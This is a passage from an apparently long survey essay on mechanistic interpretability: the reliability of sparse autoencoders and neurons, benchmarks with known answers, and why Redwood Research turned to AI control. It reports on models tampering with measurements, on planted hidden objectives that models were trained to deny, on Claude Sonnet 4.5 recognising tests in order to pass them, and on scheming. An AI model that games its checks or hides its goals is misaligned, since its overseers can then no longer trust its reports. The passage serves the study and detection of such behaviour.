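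A second doubt is whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. The Conjecture researchers had reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two autoencoders of the right size should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoding and decoding, where 1 means the same direction.

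The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, where each had about 33,000, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Across nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to understand, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that another would have found. Older autoencoders, which use the penalty on strengths, shared more features with each other than TopK autoencoders did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

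Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the EleutherAI figures, because the team used a different model and required only the decoding directions to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

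Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was chosen because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. Although individual unstable features differed between runs, as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space. An autoencoder can therefore find a real region of activations even when there is no single correct way to divide it into features.

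A readable description isn't conclusive evidence either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced plausible descriptions even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Autoencoders have also been compared with probes, which are trained to detect one chosen property. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it made autoencoders a lower priority. Researchers from MIT and elsewhere compared the two that year under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets but brought no consistent improvement. Probes need labelled examples, however, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding properties that nobody had thought to look for.

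### The argument over single neurons

Autoencoders are worth using despite their errors only if neurons are too tangled to study directly. Transluce had already questioned that premise in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that circuits traced through neurons need about as few units as circuits traced through autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that most neurons are understandable as they are.

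Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped to establish the opposite view. At OpenAI he started the project that first described neurons automatically. In 2023 that project rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 7% more have two related functions and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

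These figures come from preliminary audits with a tool that inferred a neuron's functions from the text leading up to each activation. Cammarata warns that they depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool could also report differences that didn't exist. It listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often just predicting the word "boat".

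Cammarata argues that neurons develop by extending what they already do. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, but Cammarata considers the second an extension of the first. Some of the disagreement with earlier researchers is therefore about definitions, although the models and tools have also changed since 2023.

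A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons by their effects in another Alibaba model, a mixture of experts, which sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge given a description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles the right passage. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

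Shone and Dunlap supported part of this argument in November by looking at a neuron's output instead of its triggers. Their method estimates which words become more likely when a neuron adds its output to the model's running sum. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. By this measure the "John" neuron has one role, although the hacking tool and the Gospel have only that name in common. The 1% figure can't be combined with Cammarata's 90%, because the first describes single activations and the second describes whole neurons.

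Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so understanding each neuron is only a start. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore have the same weakness against trained classifiers as autoencoders do, but using them requires no additional training.

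The number of neurons is a problem too. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a perfect description, no one could read 286,000 of them to understand one word. In the model Goodfire tested, including a group of neurons that is always active raised the share kept from 8% to about 18%. The anonymous group behind this reply has no earlier record in the field and has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

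In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many features into the running sum, where space is scarcer, but not into the neurons, where the features would interfere with each other too much. If this is right, researchers could still need autoencoders for the running sum.

### From a catalogue to an explanation

A catalogue of features or neurons shows which texts activate each one and, if researchers intervene on it, how it affects the model's output. The catalogue covers only behaviour that the sampled text brings out. In one of the larger dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15% of 131,000 features were never active across 10 million words and word pieces, compared with 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A feature that matters only in a rare and dangerous situation could easily have no description.

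A catalogue of features also leaves out how the features work together. To find out what drove a feature that predicts closing brackets, Cunningham and colleagues had to switch off features in earlier layers one by one. Reading the connections from the weights would be quicker, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why this is unreliable. Because a model squeezes so many features into a small space, two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection, which suggests a role that neither feature has.

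In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features could one day guarantee that the model would not deceive people. That would require a list with nothing important missing, and no autoencoder has produced one. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in priorities towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

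## Tests with a known answer and practical use

Some months after Redwood published causal scrubbing, Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by downstream tasks, meaning practical tasks with checkable results. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, he gave the examples of using an explanation to construct inputs that fool the model or to tell which of several mechanisms the model is relying on. He still wanted researchers to use causal scrubbing scores as a target while searching for explanations, with the downstream task as the final check. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict web text but judge largely by whether they write sensible answers. In his later review, he dropped faithfulness scores altogether.

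Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris discussed the reasons for such a change in a late 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* An explanation can recover most of a model's loss without covering anything that makes the model capable. GPT-2 small's loss is most of the way to GPT-4's on a scale that starts from a model with its outputs averaged out. One participant estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and might leave out the abilities that worry safety researchers. Another replied that GPT-4's advantage probably lies in a few crucial places, so an explanation of those places could be useful even with a lower score. If researchers test an explanation on a downstream task, they don't have to agree on a percentage, because they can compare it with other methods people would use for the same job.

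The idea has gained followers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem and give measurable results. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work this way. Others had the idea early too. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, discussed a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, which are flaws deliberately hidden in a network.

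### Detecting tampered measurements

An AI system trained to score well on some measurements may learn to fake them. For example, a model that writes code might change the tests instead of fixing the program. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and three colleagues, all at Redwood, tried to detect such tampering from a model's activations.

Roger and colleagues built four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the detector doesn't get during training. In "trusted" examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the rest, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the true answer is no, and the researchers call these cases fake positives.

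| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Training examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a list after a short program runs | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | Codegen, 350 million weights |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target | 3,825 | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | 5,313 | MPT, 7 billion |
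| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | 113,560 | Codegen, 2 billion |

In one vault program, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Other lines of code replace the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. All three measurements are positive, although the diamond is gone.

The score is the chance that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If it rates two real positives 0.9 and 0.6 and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.2, the real one is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75.

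Two simple baselines retrained the whole model to predict measurements, one on trusted examples only and the other on everything. The main alternatives started from the second of these models and trained a linear probe on its activations:

- **Evidence of tampering.** The probe learns to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted ones. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some of the measurements but not all.
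- **Dirtiness.** The probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look stranger than real positives.
- **Concept erasure.** Researchers first remove the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative measurements. With a direction of (1, 0), for example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They then train the probe on trusted examples, so that it has to use something other than the direction they removed.

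Roger and colleagues also trained a detector on the true answers, to show the best result they could expect. On the stories, all three probes beat the baselines but fell far short of that detector. The tampering probe did best there and also beat the baselines on text properties. Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper reports their performance inconsistently. They are well below the best possible result in the main discussion but close to it in a summary table. On function correctness, the baselines did better than the probes. The model was poor at predicting the test results, which limited every method.

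Function correctness is also the dataset closest to a problem developers already face, while the diamond programs are the least realistic. The probes' success on other datasets is evidence that activations contain useful information, but it didn't require an explanation of how the model keeps track of a diamond. The benchmark study didn't include a mechanistic explanation, which would have to do better than a probe to justify the extra work.

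### Models built around a known circuit

Researchers had been checking circuit-finding algorithms against circuits found by hand, which could themselves be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built models whose circuits they knew in advance. This was also independent work, from a MATS cohort with a mentor from FAR.AI. FAR.AI supplied the computing, and the Long-Term Future Fund was one of two funders.

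The tool Tracr turns a simple program directly into a network's weights. The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to copy the programs step by step. During training, they replaced an activation in the network with its value from another input, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

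A network can pass these swaps even when parts outside the intended circuit can affect its answer. Suppose one part of a network should calculate 3x + 2, while a second part adds x and a third subtracts it. The extra parts cancel out, so the network gives the right answers and passes every swap in the first part. But changing the second part alone would alter the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations outside the intended circuit during training and penalised any effect on the answer.

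The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of Redwood's indirect object circuit. Most took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. The researchers used 16 of them to compare five circuit-finding methods.

ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. If one result from each method were picked at random, ACDC's would score better about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison based on hand-made circuits had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many swaps at once instead of running each one, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version that takes several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

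The training method may have affected this ranking. It left the networks with unusually small gradients (the rates at which the output changes with the activations), which put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The answer key may also be imperfect, because setting activations outside the circuit to zero changed some of the networks' outputs. Each network runs only one small algorithm, so the collection can't test sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues treat the collection as a minimum standard: a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be faithful on a large model, but one that passes may still fail there.

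### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Two of InterpBench's creators also worked on *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Most of its authors come from universities and none from a frontier lab. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in models with up to 8 billion weights. Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but final scores come from hidden test examples.

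One half of the benchmark compares circuit-finding methods and separates two aims that earlier studies often mixed. A researcher may want only the components that help the model answer correctly, or every component that affects the answer. Redwood's negative name movers belong in the second kind of circuit but not the first. For the second aim, the benchmark uses this score, where lower is better:

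distance = average of |1 − faithfulness| over all circuit sizes

Suppose the faithfulness of a method's circuits rises steadily from 0 with no connections to 1 with 20% of the connections, then stays at 1. The gap between faithfulness and 1 averages 0.5 over the first fifth of the range and is 0 over the rest, so the distance is 0.1.

Lower scores are better. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75. Exact patching, which tests each connection separately, scores 0.02, and several faster approximations score 0.03. These methods do worse on the harder science questions, where the best score in Llama-3.1 8B is 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

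The benchmark also includes a model with a known circuit, built with InterpBench's method. On this model, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one. Exact patching, which found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, scores only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. The best approximation scores 0.81. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its low score.

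The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the activations that represent one step of an algorithm. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm should answer 32 instead of 42. A method passes if moving the activations it finds from the second sum to the first makes the model answer 32. The table shows how often four methods passed, averaged over the model's layers. "Position" is the place of the right answer in a list of options for a science question.

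| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this step | 76% | 74% | 31% | 54% |
| Unprocessed activations | 63% | 69% | 33% | 47% |
| Principal component analysis | 64% | 72% | 32% | 37% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54% | 55% | 32% | 38% |

Sparse autoencoders did no better than the unprocessed activations and often did worse. Even the best method failed almost half the tests of carrying. But every method in the table used the correct algorithm to guide its choice of activations, so the comparison doesn't test how well autoencoders find unexpected properties. This half of the benchmark also leaves out questions the model gets wrong.

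### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to behave in an undesirable way and another group tries to find out what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because participants can't take part again once they know the answer. The researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent. *AuditBench* was a joint project between Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS and the University of Freiburg.

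The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers trained each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents that describe it. They also trained the model not to admit to the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

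The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and in most tests had one additional tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, for 896 trials per tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of trials. The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best one had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

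The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. One of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

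Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders published by Goodfire. The autoencoders showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the helper-model tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, so the agent didn't need internal access to find this behaviour.

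The agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool provides. When a model had learned to write programs that work only for the examples given, the autoencoders showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The helper-model tools may have succeeded largely because they required little of the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, the success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. A more capable agent might therefore get more from the internal tools.

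### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow subject can leave an obvious trace in its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. All four authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

Their software looks for surprising answers from open models, mostly to real users' prompts, and has an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the names of a short function's inputs caused Google's Gemma 3 27B to get the range of the function's random output wrong. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

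These experiments provide questions with known answers. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the inputs changed the frequency by about 83 points.

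Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, and the third was a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, either for Gemma or for a smaller Alibaba model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help. Karvonen and several colleagues had helped to create two of the three tools, so they had reason to want them to work.

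The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Planted behaviour is different because the relevant concept is often missing from the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look at the concepts active just before it replies and pick one that nobody has mentioned. When the cause is in the prompt, a careful reader can see it without any tool.

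Karvonen and colleagues let the tools in this test read activations but not ablate or otherwise change the model, because such changes would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against tools that describe activations, but not against circuit research, which relies on changing the model. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can find such causes by editing prompts, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. Interpretability would be more valuable for causes that no prompt edit can isolate, but there would be no known answers to test the tools against.

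Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models were about as accurate as Opus was when it made predictions from reading the conversation. After the same training, each of two small models could predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. This suggests that they learned from the training examples and had no special access to their own workings.

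### Useful explanations that may be false

An explanation can help with a task and still be wrong about the mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses the example of sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order. If researchers replace part of a model with something simpler that gives the same output, the replacement may calculate that output differently, and it could then differ from the model on untested inputs.

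Redwood's benchmark has a related weakness. A program generated the diamond examples from templates, and Roger and colleagues warn that a probe may score well by picking up patterns that wouldn't exist in more realistic data. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, criticises the whole practice of using interpretability tools but judging them by a chosen downstream measure, calling it "quietly broken".

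How serious this is depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to filter harmful requests can test a probe on new requests and replace it when it starts to fail. But knowing that a model will never do something requires a correct account of the mechanism, because tests may not include the situations that matter. A poor result on a task doesn't prove that an explanation is false. For example, the autoencoder features for programming competitions were relevant to the planted behaviour, but the agent failed to make use of them.

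### Internal evidence on released models

Outside groups have had few chances to use evidence from inside the most capable models. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), external auditors generally couldn't see the activations of unreleased models, despite calls for greater access. Apollo Research tested o1 without this access. Even the METR and Redwood researchers who worked inside OpenAI in 2026 studied its agents' behaviour and reasoning rather than their activations.

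Outsiders can go further with open models. For example, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in Ai2's model and Transluce described Llama's neurons, though neither model was among the leading commercial ones.

The labs can use internal tools on their own commercial models before release. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, for instance to look for negative emotions that the models didn't express in words. Karvonen and colleagues note that the published reports present most of these findings with caveats, because there is no independent way to check them.

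Anthropic researchers have also used a natural-language autoencoder to investigate four puzzling behaviours. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The tool pointed to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues later gave Opus descriptions of all four behaviours without their causes, and it could guess the cause each time. The Anthropic researchers could have got the same list of possible causes by asking a chatbot, though the tool may still have saved them time by drawing attention to the right one.

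## Researchers' own accounts of stopping and continuing

In December 2023 Neel Nanda agreed with Shlegeris and Greenblatt that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything except interpretability research. Redwood had already left the field. Nanda kept his team at Google DeepMind working on it and gave up on full reverse engineering only later. Others at OpenAI and Goodfire still pursue full reverse engineering. These researchers have explained their choices in podcasts, essays and forum comments.

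### Why Redwood stopped

Shlegeris remembers losing confidence in mechanistic interpretability around December 2022. While the REMIX participants had a week off, he wondered whether it deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The causal scrubbing scores looked bad, but he also had to decide what it would mean to understand a model and how much low scores mattered. He became more sceptical the more he thought about it.

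Greenblatt adds that Redwood's work didn't seem to be advancing the field, and that the field seemed less advanced than the team had believed. From reading papers, the team had thought researchers understood their models better than they did, though he says Redwood may have read the papers carelessly.

The team also tried to work out what developers would use interpretability for. They looked for problems that nobody could solve without access to a model's internals and asked what the first research project on each should be. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that many of these projects didn't require an explanation a person could understand, and that a specific problem very often had an easier solution. In one project from this period, the team tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour, while the model was running. They started with complicated methods,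 some related to causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt regrets how long the team took to find this out.

Redwood arrived at AI control by asking what a developer should do if it had to build very powerful AI straight away. Shlegeris had given talks on this question for years, and after one discussion of it, Greenblatt began working on it full-time. He noticed that almost all the measures he could clearly describe either prevented a model from doing damage or detected its attempts. Researchers could test such measures and improve them quickly, which made this work more attractive than a long search for better explanations. Greenblatt now thinks the team slightly overrated this advantage.

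### How Shlegeris's verdict changed

Shlegeris has judged largely the same results several times. At first he considered the explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete". By his 2023 comment, he no longer knew what to make of the scores. His later review, written after the dialogue with Nanda, is his harshest. He wished that Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations or researched interpretability at all, though he was glad of causal scrubbing because it had helped convince Redwood to stop.

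In the podcast, which came out in January 2026 after about five months of editing, Shlegeris is less critical of the field but no less critical of Redwood's decision to enter it. He and Greenblatt agree that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability, though Shlegeris now believes the research is worthwhile for a different reason from the one that first attracted him. He calls Nanda's wish to publish papers that "show something good happening" constructive. He and Greenblatt tend to focus more on what a project failed to do, and they want researchers to admit when they have replaced one goal with another.

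### What Redwood's researchers think they did wrong

Shlegeris most regrets how he chose to work on interpretability. He thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, so he picked a field that seemed to reward that skill, but it turned out not to be the one that mattered most. He now thinks Redwood's strength was strategy, such as working out what to do when an AI company is in a hurry and its safety staff have few resources. Ambitious interpretability had little use for that strength because it aimed to make such compromises unnecessary.

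He also thinks Redwood put too much effort into general methods and ran too few quick experiments. In his view, its researchers should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting whatever was interesting. They could have listed basic experiments that nobody had tried and started with the easiest. If they had learned nothing from a long run of small findings, they could have stopped without losing much.

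Shlegeris describes an experiment of this kind that he would still like someone to do. A researcher trains a probe to separate English texts about mathematics from German texts about economics. The probe can succeed by detecting either the language or the subject, so the researcher tests it on German texts about mathematics to see which it has learned. After a hundred such experiments with different pairs of properties, the researcher might be able to predict which property a model represents more strongly.

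Greenblatt is blunter and thinks that he and his colleagues were not very good at research at the time, especially at deciding what to try first and when to give up. Like Shlegeris, he also doubts that models divide neatly into parts, so explaining a network through its low-level mechanisms may be the wrong approach altogether.

The diagnoses have different implications for other groups. A better team could have succeeded with the same goal if Redwood mainly managed its projects badly, but would have failed too, though sooner, if models have no tidy structure to find. Shlegeris and Greenblatt believe both explanations are partly right, but can't show how much each factor contributed because nobody can repeat the 2022 work with a different plan.

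They were also speaking about three years after the events, as leaders of an organisation that now specialises in AI control. Their current work looks better justified if Redwood was right to leave interpretability. Their criticism of the field is partly about Anthropic, which used to compete with Redwood for recruits. Greenblatt fears that Anthropic's leaders are counting on interpretability to solve far more of the safety problem than it is likely to. None of this makes their account false, and much of it is unflattering to them.

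### The ambitious research Greenblatt would still back

Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected. It now favours feasible projects whose benefits depend on a complicated chain of events, and it may be neglecting research that would obviously matter if it worked. He thinks AI safety as a whole has the same problem. People have spent years on a few ambitious ideas and given little attention to very different ones.

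One idea he would support is a decoder for models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Researchers would train the decoder to translate those numbers without first explaining the components that produced them. He compares this to programs that learn to translate between two languages without example translations. A good decoder would show which options the model had considered and why it preferred one of them.

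Greenblatt thinks this might be easier than explaining how current models choose a word. Current models rarely need many steps of general reasoning to produce a single word, so researchers often study habits the model learned in training. Extended reasoning may be more orderly than these habits. Few models reason at length in this way yet, but researchers could practise on the short stretches of reasoning that current models do internally, or on experimental designs such as Coconut, which reasons in lists of numbers. A model that first learned to reason in English might be easy to decode initially, but Greenblatt worries that long further training could move its reasoning far from anything English can express.

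He would also study how models make decisions when pursuing goals, using large interventions such as retraining only some layers. He points out that people can learn how crows make decisions without understanding a crow's neurons.

### The 2023 dialogue

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources, although he thought it was far from being useful. Nanda argued that models could have turned out to be a complete mess but had not, citing induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text.

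Shlegeris replied that induction heads don't exist, at least not in the sense of heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. He guessed that by his preferred measure the hypothesis might explain less than 1% of what was going on. Nanda thought this was far too low and suggested replacing the heads with a program that does only strict induction, to see how much of the loss from removing them it recovers. Shlegeris then guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought that was about right. Nanda didn't claim that these heads do only induction, but he thought it was enough that they ruled out the possibility of models being incomprehensible.

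Nanda's best example of a well-understood component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. When his MATS fellows restricted the head to roughly this job, it kept 77% of its benefit across ordinary text. When the head was restricted to a more specific account of the job, it kept 30–40%. Shlegeris said this was not a complete explanation and that safety work might require "many nines of reliability".

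Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at about 99%, because only a small share of performance separates GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Nanda admitted that he would be much less optimistic if he accepted this. He expected models to consist of many simple rules that interact in complicated ways, so 99% seemed wildly ambitious to him. But he suspected that clumsy ablation caused some of the missing performance. For example, one head may partly cancel another's output, so replacing one of them disturbs the other's effect. Shlegeris asked why he didn't draw the simpler conclusion that the explanation was wrong.

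They also discussed whether interpretability could rule out scheming. Greenblatt argued that any components an explanation leaves out could contain the scheming, and that even a complete explanation would probably be an enormous program whose parts might interact in unforeseen ways. He therefore doubted that interpretability evidence would lower his estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. If a developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20%, or odds of one to four, a tenfold reduction gives odds of one to forty, or about 2.4%.

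Greenblatt thought it could be much easier to prove that a model was scheming, for instance by using an explanation to find inputs that make it try to take over. But interpretability would have to compete with simpler methods there too. When the moderator suggested watching for neurons associated with deception, Greenblatt said a probe trained to detect deception would work better. Nanda agreed that researchers should try the probe first, though he would trust an autoencoder feature somewhat more if they could find one.

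Shlegeris proposed a test of Nanda's hope that partial explanations could capture what makes large models capable. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model, and add it to the small one. The explanation would pass if it closed 80% of the performance gap. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected such explanations to fail, and Nanda was interested but not very optimistic. The dialogue ended without a consensus.

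### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda of MATS dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". His team announced its change of direction that winter in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

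The team was disappointed with the progress of full reverse engineering, including its own. Its experience with sparse autoencoders closely resembles Redwood's with causal scrubbing. During 2024 the researchers made autoencoders copy activations more accurately, but didn't know how accurate the copies had to be. They learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

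Models had also begun to show behaviour that mattered directly for safety, such as recognising when they were being tested. But they did this in long chains of reasoning and while using software tools, where most existing interpretability techniques worked poorly.

The Google DeepMind team's main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests, and autoencoder features worked no better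 than this simple method. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to be sure such an intervention reveals behaviour rather than causing it.

The team drew a general procedure from such cases. Researchers choose a safety goal and a matching proxy task, then try the simplest methods first. They may explore without a proxy task, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks and move on if no suitable task emerges. The team is aware that researchers can optimise too much for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

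This is close to what Shlegeris and Greenblatt had wanted in 2023, and in the podcast Greenblatt says that he and Nanda mostly agree. The remaining difference is largely in their teams' skills. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that they were unusually good at working with model internals, so they looked for safety problems where this helps. Redwood moved away from internals because it thought its own strength was strategy. The Google DeepMind team doesn't think its new work counts as mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and doesn't mind. Its announcement also invites other researchers to join the team.

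A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who think small improvements can reduce the risk should usually prefer them.

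### Changing the method instead of the goal

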